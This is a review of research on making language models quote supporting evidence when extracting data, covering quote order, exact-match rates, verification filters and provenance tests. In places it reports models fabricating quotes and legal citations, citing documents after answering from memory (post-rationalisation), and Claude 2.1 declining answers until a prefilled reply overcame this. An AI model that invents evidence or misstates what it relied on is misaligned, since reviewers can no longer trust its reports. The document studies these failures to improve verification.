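Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, compared three prompts on five classification tasks, using 300 items from each. One prompt asked only for a label, one for a label followed by supporting quotes, and one for the quotes followed by the label. All three included worked examples. The models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

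| Task | GPT-4: no quote | GPT-4: label first | GPT-4: quote first | Gemini: no quote | Gemini: label first | Gemini: quote first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 89.3% | 89.7% | 86.1% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Scientific claims against abstracts (SciFact) | 84.3% | 87.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Personal attacks in comments (WikiAttack) | 77.7% | 79.0% | 74.3% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
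| Treatment effects in trial articles (Evidence Inference) | 80.9% | 87.0% | 88.8% | 76.7% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Health claims against reviews and trials (HealthFC) | 73.3% | 83.5% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

The largest gains came on Evidence Inference and HealthFC, the two tasks with long documents. On the other three tasks, the effect was small and sometimes negative. Evidence Inference is the closest of the five to structured extraction, because the model has to report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome.

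The quote-first figures exclude every item for which the model didn't return a genuine quote. On Evidence Inference, that excluded 40% of GPT-4's 300 items, so its 88.8% is 159 correct answers out of 179. The excluded items may well have been the hard ones, in which case some or all of the gain comes from dropping them. Gemini on HealthFC gives a cleaner comparison because only one item was excluded. The gain there was 3.2 points, or about ten answers, which could be chance.

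The worked examples also differed. Those in the prompts that required quotes included evidence that people had marked, which may have taught the model what to look for even if writing out its own quote didn't help.

A more recent paper, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), tested models on much longer texts. The models answered questions either directly or after listing the numbers of the lines that the answer came from, which requires the same search as quoting those lines. In one set of texts, made of unrelated single-sentence facts, the three models tested were almost always right with either prompt, which left little room for improvement. In the other set, a sentence was hidden in up to a million characters of book text, and the questions did not repeat its wording. For example, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the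 question is which character can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish.

On these harder questions, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models scored 9 to 19 percentage points higher with line references at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters. Among the open-weight models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning gained 3 to 12 points, GLM-5.2 gained up to 16, and GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing. The scores at each length seem to be based on only 32 answers per model and prompt, so a gain of 9 to 19 points means three to six more correct answers. However, the gains recurred across several lengths.

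The two prompts differed in more than the line references. The one that required evidence told the model to use only the supplied text and to answer "NA" if the text did not contain the answer. The other asked for a short answer and explicitly allowed logical inferences. Some of the improvement may come from these other differences.

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) recommends having the model quote from long documents before it answers questions about them. Anthropic tested this by stitching passages from a US government publication into documents of 70,000 to 95,000 tokens and asking multiple-choice questions about them. Telling Claude Instant 1.2 to copy relevant quotes into a scratchpad before answering improved its accuracy in every direct comparison. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported only that quotes and worked examples together raised accuracy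 from 93.9% to 96.1%, so the contribution of the quotes alone is unknown.

In a more famous result from the same year, Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on a recall test from 27% to 98% just by starting the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" (Willison, 2023). *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, published by The Decoder, explains that Claude 2.1 was reluctant to answer on the basis of a single out-of-place sentence, and that the added words overcame this reluctance. The 71-point gain therefore mostly measures how often the model had declined to answer, and is not strong evidence for quoting first. Users also cannot repeat the trick on current Claude models, which no longer let them write the start of the reply.

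### What a perfect quote would be worth

Quoting first is appealing partly because of experiments in which models are given the quotes and don't have to find them. *LLMQuoter* (2025) tested models with either the full context or only the correct quotes. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly from the full context and 88.5% from the quotes. The smallest model tested, with about a billion parameters, went from 24.4% to 62.2%.

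Elbakian and Carton also tested giving the models the evidence that people had marked, along with the document, in the prompt. On the scientific claims, both models then labelled 94.7% of items correctly, compared with 83 to 84% when they had to find their own quotes first. Imperfect quoting therefore lowered accuracy on that task by roughly 11 points.

When GPT-4 quoted first, its errors on the health claims and the scientific claims mostly had different causes. It got 55 labels wrong on the health claims. In 40 of those cases, it had missed most of the marked evidence and gave the right label once the prompt supplied it. On the scientific claims, missed evidence explained only 5 of 50 errors. In another 30, the model had left out little of the marked evidence and answered correctly when the prompt supplied that evidence, so other passages it quoted had probably misled it. Asking for "all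 relevant quotes" would help with the errors on health claims but might add to the errors on scientific ones.

### Quote first or answer first?

Windisch and colleagues specified a two-line answer, with the label on the first line and the quote on the second. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the quote comes first, which is the order most people have in mind when they expect quotes to improve accuracy.

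Elbakian and Carton directly compared asking for the quote first with asking for the label first. GPT-4 was more accurate with the label first on four of the five tasks, and the difference was significant for reading comprehension, scientific claims and health claims. Order made no significant difference for Gemini. Elbakian and Carton conclude in their introduction that order does not matter, which fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-4 results.

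Asking for the label first and the quotes second beat asking for the label alone in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while asking for the quotes first did so in only five. A quote written after the label can't have improved it, so the benefit must have come from the instruction to quote or from the marked evidence in the worked examples, unless dropped items distorted these figures too. Quoting first may have made GPT-4 less accurate because it then based the label on a badly chosen passage.

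Studies disagree about whether a free-text explanation should come before or after the label. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier research, mostly on training, that favours putting the label first. In one of those studies, explanations placed after the label gave better results than those placed before it on every model and dataset. A model that gives the label first cannot carry a mistake from its explanation into the label.

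*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026), however, reports an experiment in which models were more accurate when they had to fill in a free-text reasoning field before giving a label. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, using a JSON schema that originally had only a label field. Adding the reasoning field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points in every case with room to improve. GPT-4.1 went from 77% to 98%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 54% to 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 82% to 99%, even though Sonnet was already set to reason before answering. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were at or near 100% without the extra field.

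Lin did not try the reasoning field after the label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of including it. When reasoning, a model can also compare a message with the definition of each label, whereas a quote only repeats part of the message. A schema that asks for a quote, then a short explanation, then the value might provide both benefits, but neither study tested it.

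The order of quoting and answering could affect the choice of quotes as well as the answer. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers patients' questions from hospital notes. It first drafts several answers with citations, then decides which sentences of the notes are essential. They argue that it is easier to pick out the evidence for a particular answer than to judge relevance without one. Their system came third in a competition on finding the right sentences, with an F1 of 62.9%. However, the amount of reasoning and the number of drafts varied between their test runs, so they could not isolate what each factor contributed.

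In some settings, a model picks nearly the same passages whether it gives the evidence before or after an explanation. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared the two orders and found that, on average, 87% of the passages that appeared in either version appeared in both.

Putting the label first also reduces the risk that a model will reach the limit on output length before giving it. When prompts in the benchmark study *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* did not specify an order, this happened with some models. A generous limit avoids the problem, but the added cost matters when a pipeline fills in millions of fields.

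None of these experiments is a good test of order in structured extraction. A good test would use a current model, a schema with many fields, including some absent from the source, and two prompts that differ only in whether the quote or the value comes first. No such study appears to exist. The study of satellite-testing records did not vary the order.

It is also becoming harder to avoid models that can find the passage in their reasoning before they write either field. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that reasoning is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, although these models can still answer simple questions directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain in Lin's experiment suggests that the schema's layout can still matter for at least one reasoning model from the spring 2026 generation.

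Anthropic's current advice covers quoting both before and after answering. The same guide recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts of a long document before starting the task, so that it can ignore the rest. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* gives the same advice for documents of more than 20,000 tokens. It also describes the reverse procedure, in which Claude writes its answer, looks for a quote to support each claim, and withdraws any claim for which it finds none. Neither page gives figures for how much either procedure helps. The 20,000-token threshold is consistent with the experiments, where the limited gains came mostly from long texts. Many texts used for extraction are well below that length, including all 200 of the cancer abstracts.

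## Are the quotes really in the source?

Capable current models usually copy accurately from clean text, but published match rates between quotes and sources range from 42% to about 99%. Much of that spread arises because researchers counted matches differently.

The largest count comes from Wang's table of species traits. Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 read Chinese encyclopedia entries of roughly 1,000 to 2,500 characters and attached a quote to nearly every value. The quotes averaged 17 characters. Wang searched each entry for the exact wording and found 4,891,357 of the 5,427,588 quotes, or 90.12%.

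A much smaller model did far worse. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 American accident narratives, which averaged 164 words. The model had to list the events, hazards and consequences in each narrative and copy out the supporting words. With one worked example in the prompt, 806 of its 1,555 quotes (51.83%) occurred exactly in the narrative. The rate was 54.02% with four fixed examples and 59.45% with four examples chosen for their similarity to the narrative. With no examples, the model produced no usable quotes.

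In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a looser test. Gemini 2.5 Pro read climate papers as PDFs and extracted statements such as "CESM2 has the component CAM6", each with a supporting passage. A passage counted as present if it was at least 80% similar to text in a separate machine transcript of the PDF. By that rule, 7.74% of passages were missing, or 1.44% once the team excluded text that described tables and figures.

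*VetScore* (2026) covers newer models, but they answered veterinary questions rather than filling in forms. It gives one rate for exact matches and another that also accepts quotes shortened with an ellipsis.

| Model and source text | Matching rule | What the rate is a share of | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5, species entries | Exact | Stored records with a quote | 90.1% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B), accident narratives | Exact | All quotes written | 51.8–59.5% |
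| Qwen3-8B, 35 of the same narratives | Exact | All quotes written | 70.4–78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, climate papers | 80% similar | All passages | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, climate papers | 80% similar | Passages not about tables or figures | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, veterinary sources | Exact / ellipsis allowed | All quotes written | 93% / 97% |
| GPT-5.4, veterinary sources | Exact / ellipsis allowed | All quotes written | 80% / 95% |
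| Mistral Small 4, veterinary sources | Exact | All quotes written | 42% |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table can't be used to rank the models, because Wang's 90% covers only records that had already passed the pipeline's own quote check. That check rejected about 15% of the values the model proposed, excluding abstentions, so the rate for everything the model wrote is probably below 90%. If that check worked as described, every stored quote should match the source, but nearly 10% did not, and Wang does not explain how it differs from the check that produced the 90% figure.

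Other denominators instead understate how often quotes match the source. Windisch and colleagues give match rates of 83.3 to 91.2% for cancer abstracts, but these appear to be shares of all runs, including those with no quote. More than 96% of the quotes themselves matched.

The climate figures have a similar problem. In the full run on 2,000 papers, the check rejected 1,578 of 39,964 statements, or 3.9%. In the separate test, 6.14% failed even at the loosest threshold, 70% similarity, so the two figures must come from different samples or settings.

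Longer quotes are also more likely to fail an exact match, because a single wrong character is enough. If a model miscopies each character independently with probability *p*, a quote of *n* characters matches with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one error per thousand characters, 98% of 17-character phrases would match but only 61% of 500-character paragraphs. Wang asked for phrases, while Acharya and colleagues asked for whole sentences or paragraphs, so at the same error rate an exact rule would have rejected a much larger share of the second model's quotes. Short phrases, however, can match an irrelevant passage by accident.

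Even the label "exact" is unreliable. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) describes small models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Its code labels a quote "exact" if its similarity to the whole passage is at least 0.8. The similarity is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total length of both texts. A perfect 60-character quote from a 600-character passage therefore scores at most 120/660, or about 0.18, and the code labels it "inaccurate".

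Comparisons within one study are safer. On the 35 narratives that both models read, Qwen3-8B's quotes matched the source 70 to 75% of the time when the prompt included worked examples, compared with 56 to 62% for SmolLM2. Nanyonga and colleagues took the first 35 narratives in processing order instead of a random sample, but the gap is consistent across prompts. Using similar worked examples instead of the fixed set of four raised SmolLM2's match rate by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.9), though fewer of its answers then followed the required format.

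### What the failed quotes contain

A failed match shows only that the quoted string is absent from the text searched. The model may have fabricated the passage, but it may also have paraphrased a real one, joined two real ones, copied text that the software had garbled, or quoted a part of its input that the search didn't cover. Only fabrication is good evidence of a hallucinated value, yet Acharya and colleagues call every unmatched passage a hallucination, and Wang's database records the number of rejected quotes in a column with that word in its name.

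Fabrication seems to account for a minority of unmatched quotes. *VetScore* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort its unmatched quotes into formatting differences, paraphrases and fabrications, and most fell into the first two groups. No comparable breakdown exists for the aviation narratives, where 616 to 749 quotes failed to match under each prompt, though Nanyonga and colleagues say some of these may be faithful paraphrases. People make quoting errors too. The 3,775 evidence passages in the human reference answers all matched only after the team corrected transcription and formatting errors.

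The share of GPT-5.4's quotes found in the source rose from 80% to 95% when the check accepted ellipses, so roughly three quarters of its exact-match failures were real text that the model had shortened.

Sometimes researchers prompt the language model to alter quotes. Acharya and colleagues told it to replace expressions such as "it" and "this model" with the full name. A sentence beginning "It uses CAM6" would come back as "CESM2 uses CAM6". The altered quote is more useful to a reader who sees it alone, but it can't pass an exact-match check against the source.

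In the climate papers, at least four fifths of the unmatched passages came from tables and figures. Gemini read the PDF directly, while the check used a transcript made by other software, olmOCR, and the two rendered tables differently. One passage that failed the check said that a weather forecasting system has 137 model levels, which Acharya and colleagues describe as plausible and close to the paper's wording. Leaving out table and figure text lowers the failure rate to 1.44%, but that is not the fabrication rate for the whole set, because it excludes passages where a model can misread a chart while describing it in words.

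In the species records, some quotes failed to match because the evidence lay outside the searched text. One field, which records whether the wildlife-trade treaty CITES lists the species, produced 198,840 of the 536,231 misses (37%). Only 20% of its quotes matched, and excluding it raises the overall match rate to 93.49%. Wang attributes this to the model taking the evidence from a separate database column on trade status. Overall, the model attributed about 246,000 quotes to a summary card outside the searched prose, which could account for up to 46% of all misses. Wang also blames the backslashes that the database puts before quotation marks, but does not count how many misses they caused.

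This explanation assumes that the model received the card and the trade column, but Wang describes the input as seven sections of prose and mentions neither. If the model never received them, some of those quotes may be fabrications. The CITES field also accepts the value "not mentioned", for which there is no phrase to quote. Wang is confident that the true rate exceeds 93.49%, but someone would have to read a sample of the failures to check.

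### Checking citations instead of quotes

Some extracted items have a standard form that code can look up even when the wording differs. *From Judgments to Issues* applies this to the statutes and earlier cases that Italian tax courts rely on. DeepSeek V3 lists the legal references behind each decision, and software then tries to find each one in the judgment.

The first test is a text match that ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. If that fails, a parser called Linkoln converts the citations in both texts to standard identifiers, so that an abbreviated reference and a full one can match. The last test searches for the document's number and then for its year within 100 characters of the number. The software deletes a reference that fails all three tests and does not prompt the model again, although it does rerun a judgment when the output is malformed.

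General principles of law, such as proportionality, have no number or year. They must appear both in the text and on a list of 182 principles that the project's legal experts compiled.

Two tax lawyers checked the results on 50 judgments. They marked 31 of the model's 264 unfiltered references as hallucinated (11.7%). The filter removed 29 of these and 7 valid references, leaving 2 hallucinated references among 228 (0.9%). Both were made-up cases whose number and year happened to appear in the judgment, but were attached to the wrong court.

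Twenty of the 31 were "principles", and 12 of those 20 appeared in the judgment. These 12 were ordinary legal concepts, such as fiscal residence, that the model had put in the wrong category. This report counts them as misclassifications, so at most 19 of the 264 references (7.2%) had no basis in the text. A text match alone would have passed all 12, but the list caught them. However, the experts' view of what counts as a principle shaped both the list and the marking, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is.

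Even after the invented references were removed, the lawyers considered only about 73% of the remaining ones relevant to the legal question the model had attached them to. Most of the others were genuine citations from the same judgment.

### What a strict check costs

Suppose the documents state 1,000 values, and a model extracts 950 of them correctly and invents 50 more. Quotes fail an exact match for 8% of the correct values, for harmless reasons, and for 30 of the 50 invented values. Better clean-up of the text before matching reduces the harmless failures to 2% but lets 3 more invented values through.

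| | No check | Exact match | Match after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values kept | 950 | 874 | 931 |
| Inventions kept | 50 | 20 | 23 |
| Precision | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.874 | 0.931 |
| F1 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.953 |

The exact match removes 106 entries, and 76 of them are true. In general, if *e* is the share of entries that are invented, *h* the share of true values whose quotes fail harmlessly, and *f* the share of inventions whose quotes fail, then the share of removed entries that are true is

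(1 − *e*)*h* / [(1 − *e*)*h* + *ef*].

If the model invents 5% of its entries and *f* is 60%, the check discards more true values than false ones once harmless failures exceed about 3%. If the model invents only 1%, that threshold drops to 0.6%. A check that helped with an older model can therefore do net harm with a better one, unless the matching also improves.

The real cases fit this pattern. In the legal case, bad references were common (*e* = 11.7%) and harmless failures were rare (*h* = 3%), so only 7 of the filter's 36 deletions were mistakes. The checks on the satellite-testing records mostly blanked correct fields, because the models rarely made errors.

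The climate pipeline is closer to the satellite case. After a first filter removed statements that did not fit the schema, the quote check removed 1,014 of the remaining 28,914. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 835 of those removed by the quote check to be correct. The removed statements were wrong about three times as often as the set they came from (18% against 6%), so a failed match is some evidence of an error. But the share of correct statements in the finished graph was 98.96% with or without the check.

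That last comparison could not have detected much of the benefit of checking quotes, because the judge saw each statement with the passage Gemini had written but never saw the paper. If Gemini had made up both and they agreed, the judge would have passed them.

### What to do with a quote that fails

Deleting the value is simplest, and defensible where a false entry would do more harm than a missing one. But it makes sense to first fix the harmless failures that code can handle. Zhang and colleagues strip the guideline's own reference markers, list bullets and table markup from both texts before comparing them. Decoding the backslashes would have saved some of Wang's records, as would searching every field the model had read.

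Asking the model again, as the satellite pipeline does, can recover the exact wording of a quote it had paraphrased. But it also risks letting the model attach a real sentence to a value it invented. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

Fuzzy matching, which accepts a quote that is similar enough, keeps more true values but ignores which characters changed. "The treatment did not reduce mortality" and "The treatment did reduce mortality" are 94% similar by the 2*M*/*T* formula, so a quote that reversed the finding would pass at any of the thresholds in the climate study. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether a research paper's ideas are new, uses an even lower threshold, a score of 0.6 based on matching words. But when no verified quote supports the verdict that earlier work refutes a claim of novelty, the software changes the verdict to "cannot refute" and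 marks the quote as not found.

A better use of fuzzy matching is to find the source passage and replace the model's version with it. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which extracts the established facts from criminal-court opinions, does this by locating the passage that matches the model's output and substituting the exact source text. In the mortality example, this would restore the missing "not" to the record, where a support judge or a human reader could see that it contradicts the value. The method still needs a similarity threshold below which the software treats the quote as absent from the source. Otherwise, it will attach a real but unrelated sentence to an invented quote.

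Copying quotes by position means losing the warning that a fabricated quote provides, so it suits models that seldom fabricate and pipelines that reliably check whether a quote supports the extracted data. For pipelines that keep model-written quotes, the most promising approach is probably to clean up the text and look for an exact match, then use a fuzzy search to find and restore the source wording. This search would compare numbers and negations strictly, and a person would review any quotes that still fail. Nobody appears to have compared these remedies on the same set of documents.

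## Does a genuine quote show that the value is right and that the model relied on it?

A genuine quote doesn't show that the value is right or that the model relied on the quote. Ordinary code can confirm that a trial report contains the words "planned at 12 months", but those words don't show that follow-up actually lasted 12 months. Even when a quote does support the value, the model may have taken the value from its memory of the published trial and found the quote afterwards. Anyone can check whether a quote supports a value by reading the two together. Researchers have to infer whether the model relied on the quote, because that depends on what happened inside the model. They usually do this by changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes too.

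### Does the passage give the same answer on its own?

The study of quotes from cancer abstracts tested support by asking a second model whether each quote justified its label. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, instead give the model only the passage and ask the original question again. If the answer is the same, the passage counts as *verifiable provenance*. In database research, provenance means the data that an output came from.

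Let *L* be the model, *T* the full text, *Q* the question and *A* = *L*(*T*, *Q*) the answer. A selection of sentences *P* from *T* is verifiable provenance if *L*(*P*, *Q*) is equivalent to *A*. It is *minimal* if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. Two answers are equivalent if they match exactly or if a language model judges that they mean the same thing, as with "2012" and "year 2012".

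When asked for the peak temperature of pump 7, the model answers 95 °C from the full three-sentence maintenance report on pumps 7 and 8. It should give the same answer from the first sentence alone, so that sentence is minimal provenance. The first and third sentences together also give 95 °C, but they aren't minimal, because the third sentence, about replacing the motor, adds nothing.

Lin and colleagues used this definition to test how well models identify their own evidence. They took 500 question-document pairs from each of five datasets. Each model received the question, the answer and the document with numbered sentences, and had to list the sentences that contributed to the answer. The table shows how often those sentences alone reproduced the answer.

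| Model | Scientific papers (Qasper) | Wikipedia (NL_DEV) | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | Contracts (CUAD) | Biomedical research (PubMedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 68% | 65% | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 77% | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 41% | 37% | 61% | 55% | 68% |

The averages are about 65%, 74% and 53%. GPT-4o did better on four of the five datasets than a simple search for the tenth of the text most similar to the question. The models' selections were therefore useful, but a quarter to a half of them were not enough to recover the answer.

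A failure may mean that the model pointed to the wrong sentences, that it pointed to the right ones but left out the heading that names the company they describe, or that it answered from general knowledge. The models tested are at least two years old, and they listed sentence numbers after seeing the answer instead of writing a quote along with it. Current models would probably score higher, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

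### How to find a passage that is enough

Trying every combination of sentences is impossible for all but very short documents, since *n* sentences have 2ⁿ subsets. Deleting one sentence at a time and asking again is feasible, but on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens it took more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as the original query. Lin and colleagues built a faster system, BLIP, that works in two phases.

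The first phase quickly finds a small passage that reproduces the answer:

1. Split the document into 20 blocks of equal size and rank them by similarity to the question and answer.
2. Give the model the top block and ask the question. If the answer differs, add the next block and ask again.
3. If about eight blocks are still not enough, switch to a binary search over the ranking, which needs fewer calls when the evidence is spread out.

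The second phase trims this passage. BLIP deletes a sentence from the end and reruns the question. If the answer stays the same, BLIP keeps the deletion and tries to delete two sentences, then four. When a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores the text and goes back to one sentence at a time. It repeats the pass until it can't remove any more.

The search usually succeeds within the first one to three blocks, so most of its calls involve little text. With GPT-4o-mini, the recommended version added 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of the original query and took 4 to 10 seconds. The final passages averaged 3 to 11% of the document. Roughly doubling the bill is a real expense for a table with dozens of fields per document, but a team could run the search only on the most important fields.

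The passages BLIP finds also tend to be the right ones when the correct answer is known. In two sets of 100 questions about large tables, BLIP returned exactly the correct rows for 96 to 100% of questions, depending on the set and the difficulty. When the models named the rows themselves, they got them exactly right for 58 to 83% of questions.

### Why a reproducible answer can still be wrong

BLIP reproduces the answer in 100% of cases, which the article calls "accuracy". The design guarantees this figure, because the search accepts only passages that reproduce the answer. The full text always qualifies, so every answer has verifiable provenance, even if it is false. A model that misreads "Follow-up was planned at 12 months" as the follow-up achieved will probably make the same mistake when given that sentence alone.

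The passage can also be irrelevant even when the answer is correct. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when a paper was published. One passage that reproduced the right year was a reference-list entry for a different paper from that year. They leave it to a person to reject such passages, and BLIP can supply several alternatives until the person accepts one. Calculated values cause a similar problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the 3 in the list could pass as evidence for the average.

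A passage may be enough for the model to extract a value but not for a reader to check it. In a small user study, the model listed an officer in a police use-of-force report as having used force. The passage called him an "involved officer", and readers couldn't tell from it whether he had used force.

The definition has another weakness when used to judge reliance. A model that can produce the answer without any passage can also return it when given almost any passage, including one that doesn't mention the answer. Reproducing the answer therefore shows that the passage was enough when combined with whatever other information the model has, but not that the answer came from the passage.

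A support judge can make different mistakes. Because it is given the proposed value, it may accept a reading it wouldn't have reached by itself, but it can also detect a mismatch such as "planned" versus "achieved". Running both tests would probably catch more errors than either alone, but no study here has tried this.

### Missing the evidence or misreading it

When an answer is wrong, it helps to know whether the model overlooked the evidence or found it and misread it. Elbakian and Carton sorted the wrong labels on their five classification tasks by whether the model's quotes covered the evidence people had marked, and whether giving the model that evidence corrected the label.

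| | Right label once the evidence is supplied | Still the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Quotes missed most of the marked evidence** | Failure to find the evidence | Unexplained |
| **Quotes covered the marked evidence** | Probably misled by other passages | Misreading |

Failure to find the evidence was the main problem on health claims, as described earlier, but misreading was the most common problem on two other tasks. It accounted for 46 of GPT-4's 77 errors on personal attacks in comments and 17 of its 41 errors in reading comprehension. A reviewer who sees the quote may catch a misreading, but can't tell from the quote whether the model missed other evidence.

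Elbakian and Carton also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in explanations. *Internal* faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, which is close to reliance. *External* faithfulness is whether a bad explanation signals a bad answer. They argue that external faithfulness is enough for checking a model's work, and that prompting for quotes can't guarantee the internal kind.

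The external kind varied greatly between tasks. On scientific claims, GPT-4's quotes overlapped with the marked evidence at an F1 of 0.76 when its label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On health claims, the figures were 0.37 and 0.29, so a poor quote was hardly a warning that the label was wrong. Part of the gap on scientific claims may come from the empty-field problem, in claims for which the abstract had no relevant evidence. Any quote would then count as wrong, and a model that found something to quote would probably choose the wrong label too.

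In a further test, Elbakian and Carton deleted the marked evidence from the document. Among the items where GPT-4 had missed most of that evidence, it labelled 51 to 76% correctly both with the evidence supplied and without it, on every task except personal attacks. They conclude that the documents contained other good evidence. That is plausible for long medical articles, which often state a result several times. But a model choosing between two or three labels could also have guessed or remembered the answer, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

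### Correct answers without a supporting passage

In medical reviews, assessing a trial's risk of bias means answering fixed questions about its methods, such as whether the researchers concealed the allocation of patients. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 answer these questions for 97 trials that human reviewers had already assessed. The models answered from the trial reports and explained each answer, but did not have to quote the reports. For each answer, a keyword search then picked five passages from the report, and GPT-5 judged whether the passages supported the answer.

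Between 78 and 98% of the answers agreed with the human reviewers on the direction of the risk, depending on the model and the area of bias. (The abstract gives 90 to 98%, which does not match the article's table.) The judge found support for only 60 to 65% of answers. The difference between agreement and support ranged from 11 percentage points for the measurement of outcomes to 37 for deviations from the planned treatment.

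Many of the unsupported answers, which Liang and colleagues call hallucinations, may be sound. The share with support rose steadily as the search returned one, three and five passages, so more passages might have raised it further. Some correct answers, such as "no information", have no passage that states them. The overall verdict on a trial combines the verdicts on five areas, so a report is unlikely to contain a sentence that supports it directly. GPT-5 matched the human reviewers' overall direction of risk on every trial, yet the judge found support for only about 63% of those verdicts.

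The judge's ability mattered too. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, it labelled many more answers "out of scope" instead of deciding whether the passages supported them. When GPT-5 answered with minimal reasoning, the share of its answers judged to be supported fell from 65.5% to 55.9%, and its agreement with the reviewers fell from 89.5% to 77.7%, even though the search found equally relevant passages. The measure therefore reflects something about the quality of the answers, even if 35% is too high an estimate of how many were invented.

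### Answering first and finding the quote afterwards

A model can produce a supported value without using the passage that supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany. The model receives one document that says the capital is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. Almost any model can answer this question without the documents, so it could write "Berlin" from memory and then cite the first document because it gives the same answer. The output would be identical to that of a model that had taken the answer from the document. A model might also cite the second document just because it contains the word "Berlin".

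Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. They define a citation as *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve several documents and cite them by number, but the distinction applies equally to quotes from one document.

A value that is right and supported by its quote is usable however the model arrived at it. Whether the model relied on the quote matters for predicting how it will handle other documents. A model that has memorised famous trials may do well on a test set of published papers and badly on unpublished ones. It may also enter the figure from a trial's first publication when the document it was given is a later correction. A support judge would catch this error if the quote gave the corrected figure, but not if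 the quote was vague enough to fit both figures.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model built for citing documents. They copied a few words from one of the model's answers into a document that the answer had not cited for that statement, then ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document, they took this as a sign that it matches words instead of citing what it used. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously ignored, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

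Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

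With relevant but uncited documents, the citation followed the planted words for 9 to 15% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set based on other web pages, far below the 57% for Command R+. The control can't explain the difference, because without the planted words the original citation stays where it was. The two studies used different models and chose the words differently. Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers that no longer contained the copied words, which Wallat and colleagues did not.

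The control made a large difference for documents that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited these in 79 to 90% of cases after planting, but it had cited all of them before planting. Planting raised the rate at which the model cited them for the statement in question by 11 to 20 percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents made by further training the same Qwen model with a reward for correct final answers. The agents' citations followed planted words about as often as the original model's did. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so rewarding correct answers does not seem to make a model's citations much more faithful.

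The planting test shows that some citations follow surface wording, but not what share of answers came from memory. A citation that doesn't move to the altered document may still be post-rationalised, and one that does may have been faithful before the change, since the altered document now contains part of the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra words don't change how the model arrives at its answer.

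### Changing the facts in the document

A more direct test is to change the fact itself. The procedure in *Cited but Unused* (2026) takes a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and runs the model again. The model used the passages if it reports the false value, and relied on memory if it still reports the original. The procedure discards cases where the model reports both values or neither, and excludes those where the question contains the value.

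For the sample trial report, the test would change "Forty-two patients were randomised" to "Fifty-seven patients were randomised" and check which number the model puts in the table. If the model had recalled 42 from memory instead of reading it, a support check against the original report would miss this, because the report also contains that number.

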